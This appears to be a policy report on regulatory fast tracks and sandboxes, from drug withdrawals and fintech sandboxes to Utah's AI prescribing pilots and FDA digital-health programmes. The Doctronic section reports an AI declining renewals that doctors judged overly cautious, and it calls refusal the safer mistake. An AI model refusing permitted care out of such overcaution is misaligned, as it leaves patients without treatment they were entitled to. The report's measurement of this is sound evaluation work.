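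Covis then offered a second bargain much like the first. It would limit Makena to higher-risk women and run another trial, to finish within four to six years, while the drug stayed on sale. Chari (2022) set out this plan for the company in *Proposed Path Forward While Makena Remains on the Market*. Covis argued that recruitment would be easier if women could still get the drug. The patient representative on the committee disagreed, saying that if Makena were on the market, she would find a way to get it rather than join a trial and risk receiving a placebo.

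The committee voted 15–0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit to newborns. Some members stressed that nobody had proved Makena useless either, but one of them, Dr. Ellenberg, said, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." The committee voted 14–1 against leaving Makena on sale during another study.

Covis eventually agreed to withdraw Makena but asked for 21 weeks to wind down sales, as Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey* reported. The FDA refused and ended the approval with immediate effect in April 2023, though it acknowledged that some stock was already with distributors and clinics. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) dates the original proposal to withdraw the drug to two and a half years earlier.

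More than 310,000 women received Makena over its 12 years on the market, at a list price of $855 a shot. Government programmes had spent $700 million on it since 2018. Its possible side effects include blood clots, depression and allergic reactions. If use had been steady, about 64,000 women would have received it during the two and a half years of proceedings. The real figure may be lower, because some doctors probably stopped prescribing it after the trial failed.

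Fortune (2023) called this the first time the FDA had forced a drug approved on promising early data off the market. Avastin is a partial exception, since the agency revoked its breast cancer approval in 2011 over its maker's objections, but the drug stayed on sale for other cancers. In most earlier cases, companies withdrew their drugs voluntarily after the FDA made clear that it intended to act, but a company that requested a hearing could keep its drug on sale for years longer. A few cases as slow as Makena's would greatly raise the average removal time.

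### Aduhelm and the power of a buyer

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm received accelerated approval in 2021 because it cleared deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Its trials had given conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline in memory and thinking. Concern about the approval led the inspector general to examine the whole route. The resulting review, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, found problems with three of the 24 drugs it covered.

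The drug failed commercially long before a confirmatory trial could settle whether it worked. Doubts about its effectiveness kept it from gaining general Medicare coverage, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Delays in FDA's accelerated approval drugs cost US $18B*. Most people with Alzheimer's are old enough for Medicare, so the lack of coverage removed most of the market. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

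A large buyer can therefore enforce a demand for evidence faster than the regulator that made the bargain. But if the buyer's doubts are wrong, it can also keep a useful drug from patients. Few markets have a buyer as dominant as Medicare is for the elderly.

### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the rules in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The new law addressed both parts of the delay, the time taken to get a result and the time taken to act on it:

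1. The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterwards.
2. By the date of approval, the FDA must specify the conditions for the trial, which can include its design, enrolment targets and completion date.
3. The company must report on progress about every 180 days.
4. Missing those conditions can count as a lack of due diligence, which was already a ground for withdrawing approval.
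5. A company facing withdrawal gets notice, a meeting, a written appeal and a period of public comment. It can ask for an advisory committee only if none has already advised on the withdrawal.

Makena's removal would probably have been quicker under these procedures. Covis would have had no right to the hearing that took two years to arrange, and the committee vote in 2019 might have ruled out a second committee review. But Congress exempted cases already in progress, so Makena's removal followed the old rules. Even the new procedures set no deadline for the FDA's final decision.

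FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft, explains how the agency would apply the first power. The FDA generally expects the trial to have begun enrolling patients, to have a realistic completion date, and to be progressing fast enough that the company should meet that date. If the FDA expects patients to avoid or leave the trial once they can get the drug elsewhere, it may require the company to finish enrolment before approval. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases, or for a trial that has to wait for an outbreak of an infection. According to RAPS, the FDA also wrote in an earlier draft that it would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial was not feasible.

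The FDA was already enforcing the new requirement by then. In March 2024 it rejected odronextamab, a lymphoma drug from Regeneron, because of the enrolment status of its confirmatory trials. According to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*, a Regeneron executive complained that companies did not know what "well underway" meant. In 2025 the FDA reviewed the new progress reports for cancer drugs and converted 12 accelerated approvals to regular approval after companies verified a benefit.

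Those actions show that the FDA is using its powers, but not that trials now finish sooner. Tibau and colleagues studied only approvals from 2022 or earlier. Conversion takes a median of about three years, so many drugs approved under the new rules would still have been unresolved in late 2026. If the best drugs continue to be confirmed fastest, the first drugs to finish will also give too favourable a picture.

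Starting confirmatory trials earlier also offers only a limited possible gain. In Tibau's study, the trials for 81 of the 102 converted uses had begun before approval, so requiring only that a trial had started would have changed the timing for about a fifth of them. The FDA's stricter definition could affect more, because a trial that has enrolled its first few patients may still be years from finishing.

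### What made the promises enforceable

The FDA has the most power over a company before a drug goes on sale, when it can press for progress on a trial by withholding approval, as it did with Regeneron. Once the drug is on sale, the agency has to prove its case to stop sales. A regulator loses this advantage if its fast track puts off the whole obligation until after launch.

A clear definition of failure also helped. The FDA and Makena's maker had agreed on what the second trial would measure, so Covis could not deny that the trial had failed and had to argue for an exception. A duty to collect and report monitoring data, like the one in the TEMPO pilot for digital health devices, doesn't give a regulator a clear finding of failure unless the regulator and the company decide in advance how bad the data must be for sales to stop.

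Missing a trial deadline is still the hardest breach to punish. If the FDA withdrew a drug because its trial was overdue, patients would lose a treatment that might work, and the company could say so in public. That may be why the inspector general found drugs that were still approved even though their trials were more than five years late. The 2022 law makes the threat of withdrawal more credible by tying diligence to stated conditions and simplifying the withdrawal procedure, but patients would still bear part of the penalty.

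## What regulatory sandboxes have been shown to do

A regulatory sandbox exposes far fewer people to an unproven product than accelerated approval does, because each firm tests on a limited number of customers and usually needs further permission to sell more widely. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox to applicants in 2016. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports that there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

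### How the FCA's sandbox works

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five criteria for entering the sandbox. A firm must provide or support financial services in the UK, have a genuinely new idea, offer consumers an identifiable benefit, need the sandbox to test the idea, and be ready to start.

Most of the start-ups admitted to the sandbox had no licence to offer financial services. The FCA gave them a restricted authorisation, with requirements scaled to the test and a cap on the volume of business. It can also waive some of its own rules, give guidance on how the rules apply to a particular product, or send a letter promising not to take enforcement action.

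Each firm works with a case officer, who helps design the test and its safeguards. The FCA required some firms to hold extra capital or to let specialists try to break into their systems. When a firm offered automated financial advice, a qualified adviser might check the advice. Firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies often had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. Every firm also needed a plan for ending the test early with as little harm to customers as possible. After a test of up to six months, the firm reports its results and can apply for full authorisation.

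In the first year, 146 firms applied and the FCA accepted 50, of which 41 went on to test. The other nine dropped out for reasons such as failing to find a partner company. Three-quarters of the first group completed their tests, and about 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch. One firm used its exit plan because too few customers wanted the product.

The FCA could use its sandbox to make compliance cheaper for a small test, but it could not exempt anyone from UK or EU financial law (Fahy, 2022). *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice*, a chapter of Fahy's doctoral dissertation, draws on interviews with 15 firms that had taken part and six that hadn't. Several firms thought the sandbox was no quicker or easier than ordinary authorisation. More than half said they had used it mainly to find out whether their product could be legal, rather than whether the technology worked.

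### What happened to the firms

The best-known evaluation, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, *Review of Finance*, 2024), covers the first five groups of firms in the FCA's sandbox, which entered between November 2016 and April 2019. It compares the money firms raised after entry with the money raised by firms that would enter later. Because all of these firms eventually got into the sandbox, the comparison avoids the most obvious differences between firms that the FCA accepts and firms that it doesn't.

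After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital than those still waiting to enter, or roughly $700,000 more over two years. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the 6.1% average. The effect was strongest in the first year and faded after about two years.

Cornelli and colleagues then matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 financial technology (fintech) firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, the chief executive's gender, and whether they had revenue yet. The increase in capital was again about 15%. In early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60% of the others. A sandbox firm's chance of receiving a patent in a given quarter also rose, from 0.8% before entry to 1.6% after.

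The 50% figure is easier to interpret than the 15% figure. Researchers commonly use logarithms to express changes as percentages, but zero has no logarithm, and firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters. Cornelli and colleagues therefore added one to every amount before taking logarithms, so the resulting percentage depends partly on the units in which money is measured. Methods designed for data with many zeros also showed an increase, so there is stronger evidence that funding rose than for how much it rose.

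The sandbox seems to have helped by reassuring investors. The gains were larger for young and small firms, and for money from foreign investors or investors new to the firm, who would know least about it. Fahy's interviews support this explanation, since some firms found that acceptance alone made banks and investors take them seriously, before any test had begun. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, perhaps because they needed less advice from a case officer.

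### Selection bias

The FCA looks for promising firms that are ready to test, so the firms it accepts would probably do better than average even if the sandbox did nothing for them. To illustrate this selection bias, suppose there are 100 strong firms, 80% of which will survive, and 100 weak ones, 50% of which will. A regulator admits 25 strong firms and five weak ones to a sandbox that has no effect. Of the 30 firms inside, 75% survive, compared with 63% of the 170 outside. That gap is nearly as large as the real one between sandbox firms and matched firms. Matching on age or location would not remove this bias, because no database records which firms are strong.

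The comparison between early and late entrants is less affected by how the FCA selected firms, since it chose both groups. But a firm that is ready to test with customers is often also ready to look for investors. It might have raised money at that point without the sandbox, or put off raising money until it got in. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that fundraising was already rising faster among firms about to enter, which makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

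Hellmann and colleagues studied the same five groups and reached a different conclusion. They separated the difference between sandbox firms and others at any time, which reflects selection, from the change in sandbox firms after entry. A simple comparison mixes the two. They found that sandbox firms employed more people and were more likely to raise money than matched start-ups, but found no significant improvement after entry. Their result was similar when they compared only early and late entrants.

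That disagreement is partly due to small samples. Hellmann and colleagues' main fundraising analysis included only 38 sandbox firms. They estimated that a firm's chance of raising money in a given quarter fell by about one percentage point after entry, with a margin of error from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about six. Cornelli's 3.1-point rise is well within that range. But firms in Hellmann's data raised money much more often, in about 20% of quarters before entry, so a 50% increase for them would be ten points, which is outside the range. The sandbox may have helped firms raise money, but it probably didn't increase their chances by half in every group of firms.

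### Whether customers were better off

None of these outcomes measures harm to customers. A firm can raise money, obtain a patent and survive for years while selling a product that causes people to lose their savings, and it may even survive because of that product. A high failure rate among firms can also be good for customers if the sandbox exposes bad products early.

The FCA's first-year report gives some evidence of benefits. In one test, a firm used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa within an hour, and its best rates were between 5% and 50% cheaper than the best alternative. On safety, the FCA reported that every test had followed its standard safeguards. This is evidence of compliance, but it doesn't show how many customers lost money or whether they would have lost more under ordinary authorisation.

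Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers. Five years after their first draft, *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025), a review of the first decade, concluded that the available evidence suggests that participating firms benefit but "tells us nothing" about whether their innovations benefit anyone else.

A study of harm would need different data. Researchers could follow firms for several years after full launch and compare their complaints, compensation payments and enforcement actions per thousand customers with those of similar firms that took the ordinary route to market. The selection problem would remain, and might make the sandbox look safer than it is. A sandbox test with a few hundred customers over six months would reveal little about a pension product that fails after ten years.

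Fahy raised a related danger, which critics call riskwashing. If investors and customers treat admission to a sandbox as proof that a product is safe, the product can spread faster than the evidence justifies. Fahy found no sign that the FCA's sandbox checks were more superficial than its usual ones, but acceptance reassured people before the FCA had any test results. Firms whose tests failed also did not have to explain publicly what went wrong, so other firms and regulators could not learn from them.

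### Can a firm afford to stay out?

If investors prefer sandbox firms, other firms might feel that they have to apply, but many couldn't enter because places are limited. The FCA accepted 118 of the 375 firms (31%) that applied to its first five groups.

Investors also learn little from a firm's absence from the sandbox, because they cannot tell whether the firm refused to join. The FCA publishes the names of the firms it accepts but not of those it rejects, so an absent firm may have been rejected, had no need of the sandbox, or never heard of it.

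Outcomes for other firms are better evidence of whether the sandbox was a de facto mandate. If it was, firms outside it should have lost money or customers. Hellmann and colleagues instead found gains for industries as a whole. When a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more firms outside the sandbox raised money a year later. One explanation is that a regulator's decision about one firm shows others what it will accept. For instance, after the FCA agreed that investors on a crowdfunding platform could certify themselves through online quizzes, later platforms could expect to use the same method.

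This finding is not conclusive. Only a few of the periods the researchers examined before and after entry showed a significant link, and industry totals could hide losses among a sandbox firm's closest rivals. Cornelli's comparison with matched firms can't show whether rivals lost money, because the gap between the two groups would widen whether sandbox firms gained money or the others lost it. Still, the evidence so far suggests that the FCA's sandbox is attractive rather than compulsory. Pressure from partners is the most likely exception. A fintech firm often can't run even a small test without a bank or an insurer, so it would have little choice but to enter the sandbox if that partner insisted on the regulator's reassurance first.

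### AI sandboxes in the EU and the United States

Demand for the FCA's services has since shifted towards newer technology, and the FCA's *Innovation insights* reports that demand is particularly strong in artificial intelligence and digital assets. The EU went further in its AI Act, adopted in 2024, which required every member state to set up at least one sandbox by August 2, 2026.

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto et al., 2025) describes how a company would go through a sandbox. The company applies, agrees a plan with the national authority, tests its system under supervision and receives an exit report, which it can later use as evidence in an audit. Participation is voluntary, and free for small companies and start-ups.

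Sandboxes differ from the fast tracks in medicine because the EU has little premarket review of AI systems to shorten. Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system, such as software that filters job applicants, must show before sale that it meets the requirements. The Act does not generally require a public authority to evaluate and authorise each of these systems (Ahern, 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*). A sandbox can help a company prepare, but it doesn't give the company a faster official review.

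Under the Act, participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith face no administrative fines for breaching the Act during the test, but they are still liable for any damage they cause. Researchers disagree about whether authorities can also relax the Act's requirements. Buscemi and colleagues think that authorities could temporarily excuse a company from duties such as some record-keeping, while Ahern, a law professor, lists the inability to relax legal rules among the scheme's main weaknesses. Ahern's reading seems safer for a company to rely on, since Buscemi and colleagues describe theirs as provisional.

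Ahern doubts that sandboxes will attract companies. A system that has gone through a sandbox is not legally presumed to comply with the Act, whereas one that follows the EU's harmonised technical standards can be. A company would also have to show confidential details of its product to an authority that may later enforce the law against it.

Governments may struggle to provide enough places as well. The Act requires authorities to keep up with demand, but sandboxes need a lot of expert staff, and AI covers far more subjects than finance. Some of the firms Fahy studied had already noticed the FCA replacing senior case officers with junior ones who knew less law and had less authority to make decisions. Ahern also worries about differences between countries, because companies might choose the one whose authority interprets the Act most leniently. When Ahern surveyed the 27 member states in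 June 2025, they were still preparing their sandboxes in different ways.

The SANDBOX Act, which US Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would waive much more. It would let AI companies ask the White House science office for relief from federal rules that stand in the way of a product, for two years at a time and up to ten years in all. Ten years could cover a product's whole commercial life, unlike a six-month test with a capped number of customers. A company would have to describe the risks and how it planned to reduce them.

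### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone furthest in using a sandbox for medical AI. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules, usually for one to three years, for a company that wants to test a product. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that neither state nor federal law allows AI to do this. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

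Doctronic's results for the first five months appeared in May, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors called 31% of those decisions overly cautious.

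On those figures, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 renewals and 280 refusals. Neither doctor would support about 22 of the renewals, and about 87 of the refusals would be overly cautious. The AI therefore made roughly four times as many mistakes by refusing as by renewing, and refusing is the safer kind of mistake.

But the method behind the 97% figure favored the AI. The second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the score but never lower it. Both doctors also judged the decision on information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a danger it hadn't asked about. The doctors worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and agreement between doctors and software doesn't show what happened to the patients. The state has since begun an independent review.

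Doctronic said it could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the 97% would then describe an older version.

On April 20, 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the pilot, which the board had learned of only after it went live (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Utah kept the pilot running but changed how it approves new ones. Independent clinicians now review each proposal before it goes to a working group of the board (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*). In October the state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

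Utah approved three more pilots that month. They could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines with no human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). In one of them, Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's three-party contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months from launch. Nolla may not suggest that the state endorses the product, though it can make factual statements about the agreement. This restriction addresses the riskwashing problem. Nolla also may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI. In Shavell's model, liability of this kind can make up for a lighter check beforehand, but only if the company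 has enough money to pay.

### How rare an error the checks can detect

Nolla's pilot is an example of staged authorisation, in which permission starts with tight limits on use and widens as evidence accumulates. The same idea has come up for medical AI in the UK. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes Nolla's three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
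2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

Suppose the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors. As with side effects in small drug trials, rare errors could still have gone unseen. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

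If 100 cases produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3%, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a clean record. For a clean record, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so 500 cases without an error give a bound of about 0.6%. A single error among the first 100 cases would raise the bound from 3% to 4.7%.

The table shows the chance that each number of reviews would include at least one error.

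| True error rate | First 100 patients | First 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first stage can therefore catch an AI that is frequently wrong, but even the first two stages together would probably miss a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000. If the true error rate were 3%, about 12 of the 400 patients in the second stage would get a wrong prescription before a doctor looked at it. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would cause irritation or waste money, but it would be much harder to accept for blood thinners.

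These figures assume that the reviewing doctor notices every error. If doctors caught only half, the bounds would double, to about 6% after 100 patients and 1.2% after 500. The bounds also apply to patients as a group, and the error rate could be higher for some of them. For example, doctors advise against some acne creams during pregnancy. If 5% of Nolla's patients were pregnant, the first 500 would include about 25 of them, and finding no errors in those 25 cases would be consistent with an error rate as high as 11%.

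The same problem makes the details of Doctronic's review important, and descriptions of the review differ. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors check the first 250 patients before renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. With 250 clean cases in a class, the upper bound for that class is 1.2%. If the 250 were spread evenly over ten classes, the bound for each would be 11%.

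A weekly sample, by contrast, is meant to detect when the AI gets worse. Suppose Nolla wrote 400 prescriptions a week and a doctor checked 20. If an update pushed the error rate up to 5%, the doctor would have a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. About 60 patients would have received a wrong prescription in those three weeks. If an error affected only one patient in 1,000, the AI would make it about 21 times a year, and the doctor would see it about once. The rest would be found only if patients or pharmacists reported them.

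Utah could not tell from even a precise error rate whether the pilot makes patients safer, because doctors make mistakes too. It would need to send similar cases to the AI and to ordinary telehealth doctors, have reviewers judge the decisions without knowing who made them, and follow the patients afterwards. It would also have to count people who got treatment only because the AI was cheap and quick.

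Utah is already drafting permanent rules, and on November 24, 2026 it posted a proposed law, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft distinguishes between AI that only assists a clinician, AI that acts before a clinician has looked, and AI that diagnoses or prescribes "without meaningful review". A review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. By that definition, Nolla's first 100 patients would get a meaningful review and the next 400 would not, because the doctor looks at their cases only afterwards.

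## Fast tracks for medical AI: pilots, a refused petition and new proposals

Utah's first prescribing pilot could go ahead partly because the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Since 2017 the FDA has also been looking for its own fast track for medical software. It has tested one approach on paper, refused another, and is now running a pilot with real patients.

### Appraising the company: the Pre-Cert pilot

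Much of a premarket filing for software describes how the company writes, tests and secures its code, and those methods are often the same for all of its products. The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which began in July 2017, explored whether the FDA could examine the methods once and then ask for less with each product. The final report, the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes an approach with three steps:

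1. The FDA appraises the company on matters such as product quality, patient safety and cybersecurity.
2. If the company does well, its products get a shorter, "streamlined" review.
3. The company monitors its products in use and tracks its own performance, so that the FDA can check that both remain good enough.

The FDA picked nine companies for its digital health pilot, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. To get in, they had to show "a culture of quality and organizational excellence", according to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Names Digital Health Pilot Program Participants*. The FDA chose nine because US paperwork law generally requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it collects identical information from ten or more people or companies.

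The FDA tested the approach in two ways. Its staff re-examined past filings to see whether a summary of a company's appraisal could have replaced part of the documentation. They also took new De Novo requests from volunteers, reviewed them normally, and compared the result with a "mock" package built from an appraisal and a streamlined review. The mock packages did not affect any decision and no product reached patients sooner, so the pilot could not show whether monitoring would catch the faults that a lighter review missed.

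In the tests on old filings, reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company was precertified or a full report of the appraisal. Summaries with a level of detail between the two raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal.

The FDA had few devices to examine in its tests on new filings, because the pilot had only nine companies and the tests were limited to De Novo requests. De Novo also caused a legal problem. The special controls the FDA sets for a new device apply to every later device that cites it as a predecessor, so rules written for one pilot company would have bound competitors that had never joined.

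The FDA also could not require participants to provide more information than existing law did. They volunteered a great deal, but in different forms. The agency identified 250 possible measures, covering areas such as complaints, security and how often a company had to undo an update. Because it had not set its criteria before the first appraisals, the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions.

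In September 2022 the FDA concluded that the approach was not practical without new legislation from Congress. Legislation would not have removed the most important limitation the FDA found, which was that an appraisal could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The agency also could not yet identify the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. A company with excellent engineering habits can still build a program that misreads scans, so the program itself has to be tested on scans.

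The FDA also could not tell from the pilot whether an appraisal separates good companies from poor ones, because all nine had shown a good culture to be admitted. To find out, it would have had to appraise some mediocre companies too and compare how often each group's products went wrong.

### Harrison.ai's petition

Harrison.ai's October 2025 petition proposed replacing the appraisal with one earlier 510(k) clearance. The petition covered four types of radiology software: programs that detect suspicious areas, programs that assess how likely a suspicious area is to be cancer, programs that do both, and triage programs that move urgent scans up the queue. According to the American College of Radiology, a company could release more triage software only if its earlier clearance was for triage.

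In return, a company would have to:

- write and carry out a postmarket plan that included monitoring performance
- let users export the software's results
- build the instructions into the program
- supply the software only to sites that trained their staff to use it and whose main users could read the images without it

The ordinary postmarket duties would have continued, and the 510(k) route would have stayed open.

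Harrison.ai begins its argument in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* with unmet need. The company cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and says that AI helps with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. Its software can check a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, as a radiologist would, but its nine US clearances cover only 13 uses, some of them on brain scans. At that rate, 100 findings would take about 69 clearances.

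That is a good argument that the US process suits single-purpose tools better than broad ones, but it doesn't prove that the broad tool is equally accurate on all 100 findings. Rare findings are the hardest to test because few scans contain them, and a company that could add them without a review would have less reason to collect those scans.

### The radiologists' objections

Radiologists wanted better AI tools but mostly distrusted the proposed exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (2026) opposed the petition outright. It argued that AI failures can go unnoticed because a program that misses a tumour shows the same result as it would for a healthy scan. It also pointed out that the exemption would cover entirely new products, including ones with novel designs, as well as small changes to existing ones. A program trained on mammograms has learned little about lung nodules,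 so its success with mammograms gives limited reassurance about detecting nodules.

The American College of Radiology listed changes it would want if the FDA granted the petition, but did not ask the agency to refuse it. Its members feared that a sudden increase in exempt products could overwhelm the FDA's ability to find and correct problems. Some companies might also put a product in the wrong category to qualify. Buyers would lose the public summary that comes with each 510(k), the main source of information about how a device performed in testing. The College wanted companies to publish an equivalent summary, along with their monitoring plans and results.

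The College also wanted every exempt product to report to an independent national registry. It runs such a registry, so it had something to gain, but the idea is sound, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose mammography software normally misses 10% of cancers and an update raises that to 20%. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year might see 50 cancers, so its expected misses would rise from five to ten. If the clinic raised an alarm at ten misses, it would have only a 56% chance of noticing the change after a full year. Ten clinics that pooled their results would almost certainly notice, but only after the missed cancers came to light.

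### Why the FDA refused

The petition drew more than 45 comments, most of them opposed, and the FDA refused it on April 1, 2026. Carey and Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* report these reasons:

1. One clearance shows that one device was good enough. It doesn't show that the company has mastered the methods behind it, or that it would use them again.
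2. Experience with one disease may not carry over to another. The company may need different experts, different patient data and a different way to establish the right answer.
3. The types of software are not interchangeable. Testing whether a program finds a suspicious area takes different methods from testing whether it scores that area correctly.
4. Companies would judge the risk of their own products and decide what monitoring that risk required, and the FDA would have no means of evaluating each plan.
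5. Users cannot readily spot mistakes, contrary to what the petition claimed. After a mammogram, for instance, a doctor often needs a biopsy to know whether the program's warning was right.
6. Companies with earlier clearances still submitted flawed evidence. The FDA looked at all the devices it had cleared over several years in one category of this software. It had put every one of those applications on hold, in each case partly because of the performance testing or its results.

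Both sides used the figure in the last reason. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* treats it as a sign that the FDA asks for the wrong evidence, on the grounds that so many experienced companies would not all fail a reasonable test. The figure fits either reading. The reviews protected patients if the holds led companies to fix inaccurate software, but mostly caused delay if they led only to more paperwork for software that was already good. The FDA could settle much of this by publishing how often products changed between the hold and clearance.

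The figure is also weak evidence on whether experience helps. When every application is put on hold, new and experienced applicants have the same 100% hold rate. Counting the serious flaws in each application might show a difference, and the FDA has the files needed to do so.

The fourth reason would be the easiest to fix. A revised petition could let the FDA approve each monitoring plan before the product went on sale, though that would bring back a form of review. The fifth is much harder to fix, because no monitoring plan can establish a patient's true condition sooner than medicine allows.

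The FDA could address some of Harrison.ai's complaint without granting an exemption. It often wants studies in which several radiologists read the same set of cases, and these are slow and expensive. The company would prefer studies that compare the software's output directly with known diagnoses. The American College of Radiology thought the FDA could consider relying on such studies for exempt products if their users were already qualified to read the images on their own. But these studies don't show how doctors behave with the software, and some doctors may trust it too much. Harrison.ai also wants the FDA to track how often companies drop findings from a product to get it cleared, which would give a better idea of what patients lose under the present system.

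### Updates approved in advance

The FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans to get some of what the petition sought. For example, a company applying for clearance of a program that detects collapsed lungs could include a plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would describe how the company will test each new version and how accurate it must be before release. If the FDA clears the program with the plan, the company can make those updates without filing again.

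The FDA evaluates the test and the passing score, and the company later runs the test itself. This arrangement addresses the FDA's objection to monitoring plans it could not evaluate. It also rewards a company for thinking early about how its product's performance may drift.

These plans only cover changes that a company knows in advance it will want to make. Harrison.ai objected that they don't address its main problem, since a tool that detects many findings still has to meet the same standard of evidence. A plan also helps little when the change comes from outside, such as a shift in the hospital's patients.

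The Radiological Society of North America supports the plans but notes that they are voluntary and companies apply them inconsistently. It wants the FDA to make them mandatory and to let radiologists report problems directly, because a hospital may run several companies' programs together and no single company can see how they interact. In the petition's favour, the Society adds that regulators often require a program to stay fixed after clearance, which may make it less safe as patients and scanners change.

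### How TEMPO works

The FDA refused to let Harrison.ai sell new products without a review, but under TEMPO it allows selected companies to offer devices before it has reviewed whether they work, and expects them to apply for authorisation later. The founding notice, the FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), sets out the procedure:

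1. A US manufacturer sends the FDA a statement of interest that names its device and the requirements it wants the agency not to enforce.
2. The FDA asks promising applicants for more, such as evidence that the device is adequately safe, a plan for limiting risks, performance goals and a method for analysing the results.
3. The FDA chooses up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic risks such as high blood pressure, more advanced disease such as diabetes, chronic muscle and joint pain, and depression or anxiety.
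4. The manufacturer offers the device to patients in Medicare's ACCESS programme and reports on its performance, perhaps every six months.
5. It uses the data to apply for ordinary authorisation, on a timeline it has discussed with the FDA.

The relief applies only inside ACCESS. FDA guidance says a company needs authorisation before selling the same device for the same purpose to anyone else. This limits how many people a bad device can reach, although ACCESS could still be large.

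TEMPO also gives the FDA more leverage than it had with Makena, the drug that stayed on sale for two and a half years after the agency proposed to withdraw it, because a TEMPO device has no approval to withdraw. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO*, the FDA can narrow or end its enforcement discretion if safety concerns arise or the company misses its milestones. The law firm adds that the agency has not said in advance how long the discretion will last or how much evidence a company needs at the start. That uncertainty makes the bargain less attractive to companies, but it also means they cannot count on delay to keep a device on the market.

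Patients give the enhanced consent described earlier, but the FDA may decline to enforce its rules on informed consent in research and on review boards, the independent committees that check whether a study is ethical. A patient could therefore agree to use an unproven device without a review board having examined the plan.

### The first four devices

The FDA named the first participant in its digital device pilot on July 22, 2026, and had four by August 21, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

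| Company | What the device does | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Combines glucose readings with AI advice to help screen for diabetes and control blood sugar | Patients and their clinicians |
| Cadence | Proposes starting or changing blood pressure drugs | A Cadence clinician, who can refuse |
| Limbic | Delivers talking therapy for depression or anxiety through an AI voice agent | The patient, with a clinician supervising |
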